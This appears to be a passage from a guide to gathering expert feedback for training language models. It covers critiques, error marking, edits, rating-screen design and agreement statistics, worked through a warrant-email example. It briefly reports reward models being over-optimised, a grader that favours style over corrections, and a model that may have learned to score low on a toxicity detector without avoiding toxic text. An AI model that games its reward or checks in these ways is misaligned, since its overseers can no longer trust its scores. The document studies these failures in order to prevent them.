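| From a rubric based on critiques, placed in its prompt | Up to 35%, with 1/50 of the expert samples | About 35%, with 1/30 |
| By fine-tuning on critiques and scores, in smaller batches | About 80%, with as little as 1/20 | 100%, with 1/10 |
| By fine-tuning on critiques and scores, in larger batches | 100%, with 1/3 | 100% |

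Prompting needed little expert feedback, but its benefits were limited. The expert model used ten graded examples to write a rubric for the proxy. The rubric helped a great deal with stories but not with plans, where the proxy did slightly better with its original instructions. Rewriting the rubric after the first round barely helped on either task. The expert spent most of its time checking for over-optimisation and choosing between rubrics. The researchers also tried picking the most informative outputs for critique, such as those on which the proxy and the expert disagreed most, but random selection worked just as well.

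Fine-tuning changed the proxy itself, and the researchers updated it at fixed intervals instead of waiting for over-optimisation. Collecting new critiques helped. When the researchers restarted story training, the second- and third-round proxies recovered the whole gap, but the first-round proxy, which was based only on critiques of the untrained model's stories, did not.

They also trained a proxy on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as the largest fine-tuning run on stories. It over-optimised within 200 steps after every update, while the proxy trained on full critiques was much more robust. Another variant used only the written feedback and did as well as one that also used the scores. If this holds for people, lawyers could write critiques without scoring.

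However, the two proxies differed in more than their training data. The proxy trained on critiques also wrote its own critique before giving a score, while the one trained only on scores gave a score directly. Some of the robustness may therefore come from reasoning before scoring rather than from training on critiques. Testing a proxy that reasons first but is trained only on scores would separate the two effects.

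The bigger uncertainty is the use of Opus as the stand-in expert. Because Opus also did the final scoring, recovering 100% of the gap means the stories scored as well with Opus as those from direct training, and human readers might still dislike them. Opus was somewhat inconsistent, with scores for the same story varying by 4 or 5 points, but lawyers also get tired, skip things and disagree with each other. Ye and Benton call their setup a simplification, and they ran each method only once or twice.

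The total cost may also remain high even when the relative savings are large. The smallest fine-tuning run on stories began with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 at each update. A lawyer who spent ten minutes on each would need 500 hours for the first batch alone, which would cost $150,000 at $300 an hour. Starting with far fewer isn't an easy solution, because fine-tuning on a small number of critiques made the proxy agree with the expert less than before.

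### What feedback adds to a model's own review

A developer could save the lawyer's fee by asking the model to check its own work. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested how much would be lost by doing this. They took strong answers to 500 hard questions, mostly in mathematics and code, and had a language model add a different type of error to each of four copies of every answer. One copy swapped cause and effect, one left out an essential detail, one replaced a name or number, and one reversed a logical condition.

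Gemini-3-Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then tried to improve the damaged answers, either with no feedback or with one of three kinds.

| Feedback | Errors fixed by Gemini-3-Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

For the warrant email, these correspond roughly to a rating of 1, a marked error with a label, and a critique that includes the correct date. A bare warning produced about a third of the full benefit for both models. The better model needed less help, so detailed critiques will probably become less valuable as models improve, at least for errors they can find by rereading. Rereading can't correct an expiry date that depends on a sale agreement the model was never given, so a detailed critique should remain useful for errors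 of that kind.

All this feedback was accurate, because the model that planted each error also wrote the feedback about it. Real users are less reliable. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 complaints from real conversations, and feedback raised the share of resolved issues from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. These figures are weaker evidence because an automated grader decided whether each revision had resolved the complaint, and its verdicts agreed only slightly with a human check (0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors). The test also favors models that have read the complaint, since it measures only whether they resolved it.

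The same study gives reason not to rely on an automated grader to decide whether feedback helped. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the planted errors that a model had fixed only when it had feedback, then had a stronger model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, choose between the revisions made with and without feedback. It chose the one with the fix in 80.9% of the smaller model's cases but only 54.6% of the larger model's. With real complaints, the figures were 54% and 34%.

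But the grader almost always preferred an original answer to a copy that was identical except for a planted error. It evidently had more trouble when revisions also differed in other ways. Revisions made without feedback had more changes of style and fewer of substance, and the grader seems to have rewarded the style. For example, it might prefer a warrant email with a nicer layout to one with a corrected date.

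### Marking errors

To mark errors, a lawyer highlights "until 30 June 2029" in the email and moves on. Translation researchers have the most experience with this format, and their standard scheme is Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. The rater highlights each error, chooses a category such as terminology or style, and labels it major or minor. A common formula then gives the translation a score:

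score = −5 × (number of major errors) − 1 × (number of minor errors)

The weights can rank a draft with a major error above one with only minor errors. The polished warrant email has one major error and scores −5. The other draft has the right date, but if the lawyer marks six clumsy phrases in it as minor errors, it scores −6 and loses. The formula also penalises length, since a text twice as long with errors at the same rate gets twice the deduction.

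Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a simpler scheme, ESA, in *Error Span Annotation*. Raters still highlight errors as major or minor, but don't categorise them. They then score the whole passage from 0 to 100 with their highlights visible, so the lawyer could give the polished email a 5 and the clumsy one a 70. ESA also has a special tag for missing material, which the lawyer needs for the warrant email because the draft never mentions the sale and so has no text about it to highlight.

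The researchers tested both schemes on English-to-German translations from 12 systems and one human translator. A different group of people used each scheme, and an earlier, independent MQM exercise served as the standard. Both schemes agreed with the standard on the order of 94.9% of the 78 possible pairs among these 13 sources. With ESA, a score calculated from the error marks alone ranked the translations less accurately than the raters' own overall scores did.

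The typical rater spent 34 seconds on a passage with ESA and 49 with MQM. The MQM specialists also earned twice the hourly wage, so a passage marked with ESA cost about a third as much. Kocmi and colleagues say that ESA doesn't need trained MQM specialists. That was true for their raters, but those raters were translators and bilingual speakers who knew both languages. Dropping MQM's error categories makes the form easier to fill in, but a lay reader still wouldn't see anything to mark in the warrant email's date.

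ESA is less suitable when the developer needs the marked errors more than the score. As an attention check, the researchers replaced part of some translations with random words. ESA raters scored the damaged version lower in 86% of cases but highlighted the random words in only 56%, while MQM raters lowered the score in 78% and highlighted the words in 76%. Many ESA raters apparently noticed the damage and lowered the score without marking it.

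Marks are also hard to reproduce. When the MQM raters repeated the job two months later, their marks overlapped with their earlier ones in only about 30% of cases, and in 12% when the category and severity also had to match. The new MQM raters found 0.53 errors per passage, compared with 3.37 in the independent exercise on the same material. A developer therefore can't assume that an unmarked sentence is correct. Raters using ESA repeated their own judgments more consistently than MQM raters by one measure of correlation and less consistently by another.

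*MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) reports that ratings improved when experts reviewed existing marks, whether a person or an automatic system had made them. For the warrant email, a second lawyer could check the first lawyer's marks faster than reviewing the email from scratch, but might trust those marks too much and overlook what the first lawyer missed.

### Turning a mark into a local penalty

RLHF normally gives a whole answer a single reward, which doesn't show which sentences raised or lowered it. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) used marked errors to tie rewards to the specific parts of an answer where the errors occur.

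Their raters read answers to factual questions alongside the source passages and marked three types of error. For each type, the researchers trained a separate reward model. One judged whether each part of a sentence was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, another judged whether each sentence contained a false or unverifiable claim, and a third judged whether the whole answer was complete. The reward at any point in the text is:

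reward at point t = w_1 R_1 + w_2 R_2 + w_3 R_3 − (penalty for drifting from the original model)

R_1, R_2 and R_3 are the three reward models' outputs for the piece of text ending at t, and each is zero if no such piece ends there. The weights w_1, w_2 and w_3 set how much each type counts. The relevance and accuracy models give +1 for a piece with no error and −1 for a piece with an error.

Suppose the polished warrant email has four sentences, the weight for accuracy is 0.5 (the value Wu's team used), and only the sentence with the date is false. That sentence gets −0.5 and the others get +0.5 each, so training can directly discourage the wrong date. But the email's total accuracy score is still +1.0, and adding two true but useless sentences would raise it to +2.0.

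When the researchers removed the relevance model in the experiments, answers became about three-quarters longer and contained large amounts of text copied from the source passages. When they removed the accuracy model instead, answers became short and direct but were often false. The weights given to these models need to be chosen as carefully as the weights in a rubric.

The cleanest test of local rewards used no new human feedback. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small, old model, to avoid toxic text, using an automatic toxicity detector to assign rewards in two ways. Rewarding the complete text reduced average toxicity from 0.192 to 0.130, while rewarding each sentence for how much it changed the toxicity reduced it to 0.081. Both methods used the same detector, so the further reduction came from where the reward was placed. But the detector also measured the results, so the model may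 have become better at getting low toxicity scores than at avoiding toxic text.

For the factual questions, the researchers compared marked errors with ordinary preferences from the same group of workers. Training on marks led to fewer factual errors and more complete answers than training on preferences. When workers compared 200 pairs of answers for overall quality, they preferred the model trained on marks in 61 pairs and the one trained on preferences in 49, with ties in the rest. This difference could easily be due to chance.

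Wu and colleagues report that workers took about 6 minutes per question, either to mark errors in one answer or to compare four answers. They say that marking therefore takes no more time than collecting preferences, but it took about four times as long per answer. Writing a good answer from scratch took about 15 minutes.

The workers rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a false claim, so the accuracy rewards apply to whole sentences. A developer could do the same with the warrant email. If one lawyer highlights "30 June 2029" and another highlights "at any time until 30 June 2029", they have found the same error, and the developer can apply the penalty to the whole sentence.

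### Editing the draft

The firm can send an edited draft to the client immediately. The draft also gives the developer a corrected text, with no comments to interpret. How long the lawyer spends depends on how much is wrong, and a draft that needs complete rewriting takes about as long as a new one. Wang and colleagues therefore sent only middling responses for editing, leaving out those that most annotators had called perfectly helpful or not helpful.

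When an edited text serves as the training target, the model learns to predict every word of it. Suppose a lawyer changes 10 words in a 120-word email. Each unchanged word counts as much in training as each changed one, so the corrections make up about 8% of the words the model learns from. The model also learns to reproduce sentences that the lawyer merely tolerated.

When the edit is used as a preference instead, the old and new versions share most of their words, so any difference in reward must come from the changes. The reward model will also learn whatever else the edits have in common. In HelpSteer3, edited programming answers were on average 782 characters longer than the originals, often because of added comments and explanations. A reward model trained on those pairs could learn to favour longer answers.

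The HelpSteer3 team trained a reviser with human edits as targets, and it left about 30% of responses unchanged, even when the critique had pointed out clear faults. Human editors keep most of a text, so a model that copies everything predicts most of the words correctly. The team then trained the reviser further on preference pairs that ranked a good edit above either an unchanged copy or a bad edit, and the copying stopped.

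The bad edits came from human editors, who were a different group from the annotators who had written the critiques. Early on, many editors ignored the critiques and changed whatever they thought needed changing. Their edits shortened the responses by 122 characters on average, while the good edits of the same responses added 33. The researchers suspect that this is because deleting is easier than writing. They had the faulty edits redone and required every editor to summarize their changes, which made it possible to check whether the edit had addressed each critique.

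Having experts explain errors and non-experts correct them could still save money on expert work. A lawyer could explain what is wrong with the warrant email, and a good writer without legal training could fix it. The lawyer would need to check some of the results, because a writer who misunderstands the explanation might introduce a new error, even if the email reads well.

Professional writers who improve a text may also be able to name the kinds of changes they made. *Can AI Writing Be Salvaged?* collected over 8,000 edits that professional writers made to AI-generated text, and the writers agreed on which kinds of edit the text needed.

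In the final comparison in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), writers ranked texts edited by other writers highest, texts edited by a language model next and unedited texts last. Assuming that each edit improved the text would therefore have been right on average. But the judges and the human editors were all writers, so the result doesn't show that ordinary readers would agree.

### What an edit leaves out

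The amount of text an edit changes can be a misleading measure of how serious the fault was. Suppose the lawyer changes only three words of the email, replacing "until 30 June 2029" with "until the sale closes", while a colleague who finds the greeting too warm rewrites 30 words of it. By that measure, the greeting looks ten times worse than an error that could make the client lose its shares.

Deletions are even harder to interpret. A lawyer might cut a sentence because it is false, irrelevant, or something the firm would rather not put in writing. An unchanged sentence may be correct, or the lawyer may have run out of time. Asking the lawyer to add a severity label and a few words of explanation to each change resolves most of this ambiguity, and doing so takes seconds while the lawyer still remembers the reason.

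Two lawyers' edits are difficult to compare because the same error can be fixed in many ways. Suppose an email to a client contains a wrong date. One lawyer corrects the date, while another deletes the sentence and writes, "Please call us before the sale closes, because your warrant will end then." The two edits share few words, so they would count as disagreement on a measure of word overlap, even though both lawyers found the same error and gave the same advice.

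Two edits can also be worded similarly and still disagree. One lawyer may write that the warrant lasts "until the sale closes" and another "until March 2027", which is only when the buyer expects to close. If the sale closes in February, a client who relied on the March date loses the warrant. The developer should compare what the edited emails tell the client, for instance by having a third lawyer check whether each one gives the right expiry condition.

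Advisers at the firm probably edit drafts every day before sending them, so the developer gets edits for free, though not all of them are corrections. When Don-Yehiya's team had a model sort the complaints in real conversations, the model classified only 47.9% as ones that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. One user, for example, asked for a pasta recipe and only later mentioned that it should be vegan. An adviser who shortens every greeting may likewise be expressing personal taste, but if several advisers independently correct the same kind of date, the system has a fault.

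### Matching the format to the job

Critiques are the best choice when the developer doesn't yet know what is going wrong, or wants to teach a grader how experts reason. Marks suit long documents with several separate faults, especially if training can penalize the marked passages specifically. Edits make sense when someone needs the finished text anyway, or when the right answer is easier to write than to describe. Comparisons or an overall score work better than any of the three for ranking AI systems.

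After reading the warrant, the lawyer could give all three kinds of feedback by correcting the sentence, labeling the error as major and adding, "The sale ends the warrant early." The developer can then use the original and corrected sentences as a preference pair, the label to set a penalty and the explanation to train a grader. Wu's workers similarly rewrote each answer after marking its errors.

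Poor critiques are usually too general. "Friendly and clear", for example, would fit almost any email. A developer can check for this by shuffling ten critiques and asking someone to match them to the ten drafts. Other critiques are specific but give a reviser nothing to do. HelpSteer3's critique-writing model had this problem, and a reviser could act on only about two in ten of its critiques.

A critique can be specific and practical but still wrong, so a second lawyer should check a sample of critiques against the warrant. If the critiques are accurate but the revisions still fail, the developer can ask a person who hasn't read the warrant to fix the email using a few of the critiques. If that person can't fix it either, the critiques omit necessary information; if they can, the problem is in the revising model.

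A large difference between raters in the number of errors marked per email is a reason to check their marks, since one rater may be skipping minor faults or marking matters of taste. Failing to mark planted errors is a clearer sign of carelessness. For ESA, the developer should also look for emails with a low score and no marks.

The developer should check whether edits improve the text by showing another lawyer the old and new versions in random order, without saying which is which. If the lawyer prefers the new version in 28 of 30 pairs, the developer can safely treat edited versions as preferred to the originals. If the lawyer prefers it in only 18, the editors are mostly changing style or introducing errors. Edits that nearly always shorten the text, or that have nothing to do with the critique, are also suspicious.

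An automated grader is a poor choice for this check because Gemini-3.1-Pro often did not choose the answer with the fix. The developer can get a more dependable result by planting wrong dates in some of the drafts and counting how many remain after the edit.

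## Designing the rating screen and the instructions

The person who builds the rating screen decides whether a lawyer judging the warrant email sees a sentence or a page, and one draft or five. These choices can change the same lawyer's judgment of the same email.

### How much text to judge at once

*CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether physicians judge medical answers better as a whole or one sentence at a time. The study hired six physicians through a freelance site at $25 an hour. It used 100 questions from real patients, each with three answers, one each from a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Three of the six physicians judged each answer.

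In the whole-answer design, the physicians rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that an answer was correct, was relevant to the question and communicated the risks. In the sentence design, they answered the same three questions about up to six randomly chosen sentences, highlighted one at a time.

| Measure | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 or 0.88 |
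| Agreement on relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 or 0.29 |
| Agreement on communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 or 0.27 |
| Average time per answer | 239 s | 460 s |
| Ease of following the instructions (1 to 5) | 3.05 | 2.56 |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| Frustration (1 to 7) | 2.50 | 1.50 |

Agreement is 0 at chance and 1 when perfect. The sentence design has two values because the researchers compared the sentence ratings directly and also combined them into one verdict per answer.

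Bologna and colleagues recommend judging correctness sentence by sentence and relevance for the whole answer, because a physician can check a single claim against medical knowledge, but relevance depends on everything the answer includes. They found no reliable method for judging risks, some of which, such as a missing warning, don't appear in any sentence.

The gain in agreement on correctness may be smaller than it looks. In the sentence design, the average correctness scores for the three sources ranged from 0.93 to 0.99. Two physicians who each marked a random 97% of answers as correct would agree on about 94% of them, and the study's agreement measure doesn't adjust for one mark being much more common than the other.

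The design also changed which answers looked best. When raters judged whole answers, the physicians' scored 0.78 for correctness and GPT-4's scored 0.92. When raters judged each sentence, the scores were 0.99 and 0.98. The physicians' answers were the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters mistook length and polish for correctness. Raters may also have marked the short answers down for leaving something out, which sentence ratings can't measure.

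The polished warrant email has both kinds of fault, so a lawyer could judge each factual sentence and then answer one question about the whole email: "What does the client need to know that this leaves out?"

Judging only three sentences per answer took about as long as judging the whole answer, and the results correlated above 0.8 with those from judging all six. Some correlation was inevitable because the three sentences were among the six. Sampling works for estimating a system's average accuracy but not for checking an email before it goes out. If an eight-sentence email has one false sentence, a random sample of three will miss it five times in eight.

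### Showing answers as lists of claims

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) changed only how the task was presented. Its interface uses GPT-4 to split two answers into short claims, shows less relevant claims in paler grey, and draws lines between similar claims in the two answers. Each of 160 crowd workers compared five pairs of chatbot answers with this interface and five as plain text side by side.

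With the claims, the crowd workers chose the "right" answer 66.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% without them, and took 18 seconds longer on average. Among workers who were not fully certain, the gain was 6.4 percentage points. But the "right" answer was the one that earlier crowd workers had preferred, so the claims may only have helped the new workers reproduce the earlier workers' mistakes.

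Shi and colleagues also removed questions that needed specialist knowledge, so their study doesn't show whether the interface would help experts. A lawyer's main difficulty is reading the warrant rather than matching up two short drafts. Showing the warrant's expiry clause beside each draft's sentence about expiry might help more, but Shi and colleagues didn't test anything like this.

The grey text may also cause raters to miss something important. If the client asked only for a date, the software might fade "the warrant ends when the sale closes", and the lawyer may skim past it. The interface keeps the full text available, but one participant warned that people might stop reading it as a whole. Shi and colleagues say the design isn't well suited to judging tone or coherence.

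### How many outputs, and in what order

A rater can take in several images or short videos almost at once. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025), ten reinforcement learning practitioners had 21 minutes with each of two screens. One showed pairs of clips of a simulated hopping robot. The other arranged all the clips by similarity and let the practitioners choose between groups of clips.

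The group screen produced 86.7% more preferences in the same time. Its error rate, measured against the robot's known goal, was 10.8% instead of 12.8%. Robots trained on preferences from the group screen earned 61% more reward on average, but with ten participants this difference could be due to chance. The practitioners found the group screen more useful but harder to work with.

The 86.7% figure overstates the gain in information because one choice between groups counts as several preferences. When Kompatscher and colleagues simulated every method with the same number of preferences, groups chosen by an algorithm trained worse robots than single pairs did, and groups found by exploring the clips were not clearly better than pairs. The time savings probably don't carry over to text, because raters can't see at a glance which of eight emails has the wrong date.

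Ranking a handful of drafts is more practical. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EditScore*, had experts in generative AI sort five edited versions of an image into tiers, with ties allowed. If one image is in the top tier, two are in the second and two are in the third, eight of the ten possible pairs have a winner. A lawyer could rank five short emails after reading the warrant once, but one misreading would affect every resulting preference.

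The order in which outputs appear can bias an automated grader. *MEDit-Bench* (2026) used one to compare edited videos and found that its verdicts changed greatly when the two videos switched places. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that the order of the score options, and of the criteria, can also bias automated graders.

People may be more or less sensitive to order than these graders, but guarding against order effects takes little effort. The developer can randomise which draft appears on the left and record the position. Suppose the clumsy draft wins 70% of the time on the left and 50% on the right. The average, 60%, is the fairer estimate of its win rate, and position moved the result by 10 points each way. Asking about the date before the tone may also help keep a pleasant greeting from influencing the accuracy score.

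### Labels, ties and skips

The physicians used a five-point scale from "Disagree" to "Agree", with "Partially agree" just below "Agree". Bologna and colleagues merged the five points into three before measuring agreement between the physicians, because the finer distinctions added variation but no value. Merging also makes agreement easier to reach, since raters have fewer ways to differ.

"Partially agree" is ambiguous when the statement is "the answer is correct". It could mean that the answer has a small mistake, or that the physician isn't sure. For the warrant email, labels that describe what to do next would be clearer:

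- Send as it is
- Fix the wording first
- Don't send: it could mislead the client about their rights

The instructions should include an example email for each label. Bologna's team wrote a separate guide for each of the two designs. Both guides had definitions, criteria and real examples, and the physicians could consult them throughout the work.

A comparison screen needs a button for "I can't judge this", separate from those for "equal" and "neither is acceptable". A tax lawyer who has never seen a warrant should press it, and the developer should pass the item to someone else. If one button covers all three, the developer can't tell whether the responses were close in quality or the rater didn't know enough to judge them.

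Raters may also skip the items that take longest to read, which are often the ones that most need an expert. If one lawyer skips 2% of the emails and another skips 20%, the developer should ask the second lawyer why.

### Reasons, confidence and time

Asking for a reason every time slows the work down. During two pilot rounds, Bologna and colleagues asked physicians for an explanation only when they disagreed widely with the others. Another option is to ask the lawyer to copy the words in the warrant that determine the expiry date. This takes a few seconds, and a rater can't do it without opening the document.

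Confidence ratings are a poor way to choose between screens. The physicians' average confidence was 3.37 out of 5 when they rated whole answers and 3.40 when they rated sentences, even though their agreement on relevance fell by more than half. Confidence ratings are more useful for deciding which emails need a second reader, as long as the developer also rechecks some of the confident verdicts.

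A strict time limit would encourage the lawyer to skip the warrant, so it's usually better to record the time than to limit it. Session length matters too. Bologna's physicians worked in batches of nine answers. At the average speeds, a batch took about 36 minutes when they rated whole answers and 69 minutes when they rated sentences. The researchers shuffled the questions so that tiredness wouldn't always affect the same ones.

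### Saying what "better" means

A lawyer could prefer either draft of the warrant email, because the polished one would take less work to fix and the clumsy one would do less harm if someone sent it today. If the rating screen only has lawyers pick the better draft, they will have to guess whether to judge by editing work or by harm, and a reward model will treat their different guesses as noise.

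Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied this problem with clips of a simulated vehicle. The vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. Suppose one clip shows it collecting coins while driving away from the goal, and another shows it heading straight for the goal but not reaching it before the clip ends. The first clip has the higher score so far, but the second shows better decisions. A learning algorithm depends on an assumption about whether people are judging the score or the decisions.

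The researchers tried three ways of getting people to judge by the standard that the algorithm assumes, each a change to an ordinary comparison screen:

1. **Showing the relevant quantity.** Participants saw the score, or a measure of how far the decisions fell short of the best ones. Their choices then followed the intended standard closely. This works only as a demonstration, because a developer who already knew the true scores wouldn't need human feedback.

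2. **Training participants in the standard.** This also worked closely. When trained participants had to apply their standard to a new task, however, one of the standards had no effect, possibly because the work was too tiring.

3. **Rewording the question.** This was the cheapest change and had a less consistent effect, which was statistically significant only for some standards and settings.

For the warrant email, the developer could ask, "If the client received one of these today with no further checks, which would be safer?" This wording makes the answer easier to interpret, but the answer could still be wrong.

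Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite evidence that people sometimes override their own judgement when they believe it will be used to train an AI system. The instructions should therefore tell the lawyer whether to judge this particular email or try to teach the system a general habit.

### Answering raters' questions

Some raters will misread even careful instructions, and how soon they find out depends on whom they can ask. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi et al., 2025) followed two groups of professional annotators at IBM for about a year. Seven worked for the company and could message or call the researchers. Forty worked for an outside firm, and their questions and feedback went through an intermediary.

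Two groups of annotators, one internal and one from an outside firm, wrote test conversations with a chatbot that answers from documents. They searched for relevant passages and corrected the chatbot's replies. In the pilot, both groups' conversations were too easy, with an average of 1.5 corrected replies per conversation from the internal group and 1.1 from the external group. After feedback, the averages rose to 7.0 and 3.0. Reviewers later accepted 87% of the internal group's conversations and 69% of the external group's, even though the outside firm had already rejected 309 of the first 800 its annotators wrote.

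Direct contact may explain some of this gap, but the groups differed in other ways. The internal annotators were generally more experienced and earned an hourly wage, while the external ones earned a fee per accepted conversation, which rewards speed. The internal annotators also did the reviewing, so they may have favoured their own way of working. Their conversations were longer, so the gap in corrections per reply was much smaller, at about 0.9 against 0.7.

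A survey of all seven internal annotators and 24 of the external ones suggests that practice alone doesn't correct a misunderstanding. Three of the ten external annotators who had written more than 100 conversations still described the steps in the wrong order. All seven internal annotators described them correctly.

Rosenthal and colleagues used the internal group's questions to improve the guide for the external group. A developer who hires lawyers through an agency could similarly work directly with two of them for the first week and answer their questions in the instructions everyone receives. The study supports this only indirectly, because its annotators were creating material, not rating it.

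### Letting raters confer

Luo's experts worked in pairs, discussing each set of images until they agreed on a ranking. To test this approach, the researchers compared four experts working alone with four pairs of other experts on the same images. The table shows how often they gave identical rankings.

| Quality | Experts alone | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the editing instruction | 90.29% | 93.33% |
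| Left the rest of the image unchanged | 82.88% | 95.00% |
| Overall quality | 79.06% | 90.32% |

The largest gain, 12.12 percentage points, was on whether the rest of the image had stayed the same. Luo and colleagues think one person easily overlooks a slightly distorted background, which a partner can point out. That would make the ranking more accurate as well as more consistent.

But discussion can also spread a mistake. One person may defer to another who is more senior or more talkative. Two lay readers could easily persuade each other that the polished warrant email is right, and every other pair might do the same, which would raise agreement even though the date in the email is wrong.

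Luo and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects because they had no independent record of the right rankings. They compared each pair's ranking with the majority view of the raters, and the two matched more than 97% of the time on average. This shows that the pairs tended to agree with each other, but not that their rankings were right. Working in pairs also took twice as many people, and the study didn't test whether two independent judgements per image, with a third person to settle ties, would have done as well at the same cost.

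If lawyers confer about the warrant email, each should record a private verdict first. The developer can then use emails with known errors to count how many verdicts changed from wrong to right after the discussion and how many from right to wrong. A lawyer who points to "whichever comes first" gives a colleague a good reason to change their mind, but seniority alone isn't one.

### Piloting the screen

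None of these studies compared how experts and crowd workers used the same screen. The evidence for judging by sentence comes from physicians, for discussion from image specialists, and for groups of clips from people who train robots. Crowd workers tested the claim lists. It's therefore unclear whether claim lists would help lawyers or whether judging by sentence would help lay readers.

A developer can check the screen with the raters who will actually use it. Four checks fit into one pilot.

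| Check | What to do | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated items | Show ten pairs again a week later, in the same order | Whether raters can reproduce their own verdicts |
| Swapped order | Show ten other pairs again a week later, with left and right exchanged | Whether position affects the choice |
| Planted errors | Put a wrong date into ten otherwise sound emails, and mix in unaltered ones | Whether raters notice an error that matters, and how often they raise false alarms |
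| Timing logs | Record the time per item and whether the rater opened the warrant | Skimming, fatigue and steps that take too long |

Having raters judge some items twice can show whether disagreement comes from an unclear question. Bologna's physicians rejudged six answers at the end of the study. They matched their own earlier verdict only 47% of the time on whether a whole answer communicated the risks, compared with 97% on correctness. Six answers are too few for a firm conclusion, but a developer who sees this pattern should rewrite the question before assuming that the experts hold different views.

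Both repeated and swapped pairs are needed to distinguish position bias from ordinary inconsistency. *MEDit-Bench* found its grader highly consistent when given the same videos in the same order, so repeats alone would have missed its bias. Suppose five lawyers each judge the ten repeated pairs and the ten swapped pairs, and change their minds on 5 of the 50 repeats and 15 of the 50 swaps. The 5 changes on the repeats are a rough measure of ordinary inconsistency, and the extra 10 on the swaps suggest an effect of position.

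The timing logs help explain missed errors. Shi and colleagues excluded participants who spent less than ten seconds on a response, but a sensible cutoff depends on how long the document takes to read. If the lawyers who missed the planted date never opened the warrant, the developer should put the expiry clause on the screen. If they read it and still missed the date, the developer should check the wording of the question and whether these lawyers know enough about warrants.

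## Measuring agreement and deciding what disagreement means

Two lawyers can read the same warrant email on the same screen and reach different verdicts. A developer needs to know how often this happens and why. Agreement statistics help measure how often lawyers disagree, though two statistics can produce very different values for the same data. Other evidence is needed to explain why they disagree.

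### Agreement beyond chance

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters gave the same judgement. It should be compared with how often random answers would match. In *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), people ranked four answers to the same prompt. Two people put a pair of answers in the same order 48.4% of the time, chose the same winner 33.0% of the time and gave the same full ranking 6.4% of the time. Random rankings would match 50%, 25% and about 4% of the time, so agreement was close to chance. These figures come from only 20 sets of answers.

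Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two raters, adjusts for this:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. Cohen's kappa calculates p_e from how often each rater used each label. Randolph's kappa uses the same formula but sets p_e to one divided by the number of labels, which is 0.5 for a yes-or-no question.

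Suppose two raters each label 100 answers as safe or unsafe.

| | B says safe | B says unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A says safe** | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| **A says unsafe** | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| **Total** | 94 | 6 | 100 |

Two raters each label the same 100 answers as safe or unsafe. Each calls six unsafe, and they agree on 92 answers. If each had picked six answers at random to call unsafe, both would have said "safe" 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% of the time and "unsafe" 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36% of the time, so chance agreement is 88.72%. Their actual agreement is 3.28 points above chance, out of a possible 11.28, so Cohen's kappa is 3.28/11.28, or about 0.29. Randolph's kappa sets chance agreement at 50% when there are two labels, so the same ratings score 42/50, or 0.84.

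Both calculations are correct. Cohen's lower figure is more useful to a developer building a safety filter, because the raters agreed on only two of the ten answers that either of them called unsafe. Almost all of their agreement was on answers that both called safe. Randolph's kappa suits questions on which raters have no reason to favour one label, such as comparisons with the left and right positions shuffled.

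A shortage of unsafe answers can also lower kappa. With so few, Cohen's kappa would rise from 0.29 to 0.42 if rater B changed one verdict so that both raters agreed that three answers were unsafe. If the raters had instead agreed on 46 safe and 46 unsafe answers and split on 8, four each way, both kappas would be 0.84. A developer should therefore publish the whole table and add more unsafe answers to the test, for example by planting errors.

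Studies with similar raw agreement can have different values of Cohen's kappa if their mix of labels differs. In *LexPilot* (2026), two legal experts agreed on 96.0% of their judgements, with a kappa of 0.92. In *VADE* (2026), an automated grader and human reviewers with finance or legal backgrounds agreed on 96.7% of 632 rubric items, but kappa was only 0.77 because more than nine in ten items passed. Agreement on whole answers was lower, at 81.7%, because an answer passed only if every item did. A developer who uses pass-or-fail conditions should therefore check agreement on the final verdict as well as on each criterion.

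### Ordered scores and larger panels

Cohen's kappa in its basic form treats a 4 and a 5 as no closer than a 1 and a 5. It also handles only two raters. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, with ordered scores and with gaps in the data, and *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends it for these cases. The formula is:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

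D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same output, and D_e is the average between two ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset. The nominal version of alpha counts any two different labels as a full disagreement, while the ordinal version counts distant scores as a larger disagreement than adjacent ones. For the 100 safety labels, D_o is 0.08 and D_e is about 0.113, so alpha is 0.29, the same as Cohen's kappa.

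The choice of agreement statistic changes the result. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three raters scored a chatbot's answers from 0 to 2 on whether the source documents supported them. Ordinal alpha was 0.894, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.848. Fleiss' kappa is related to Cohen's kappa but handles more than two raters, and it ignores the order of the scores.

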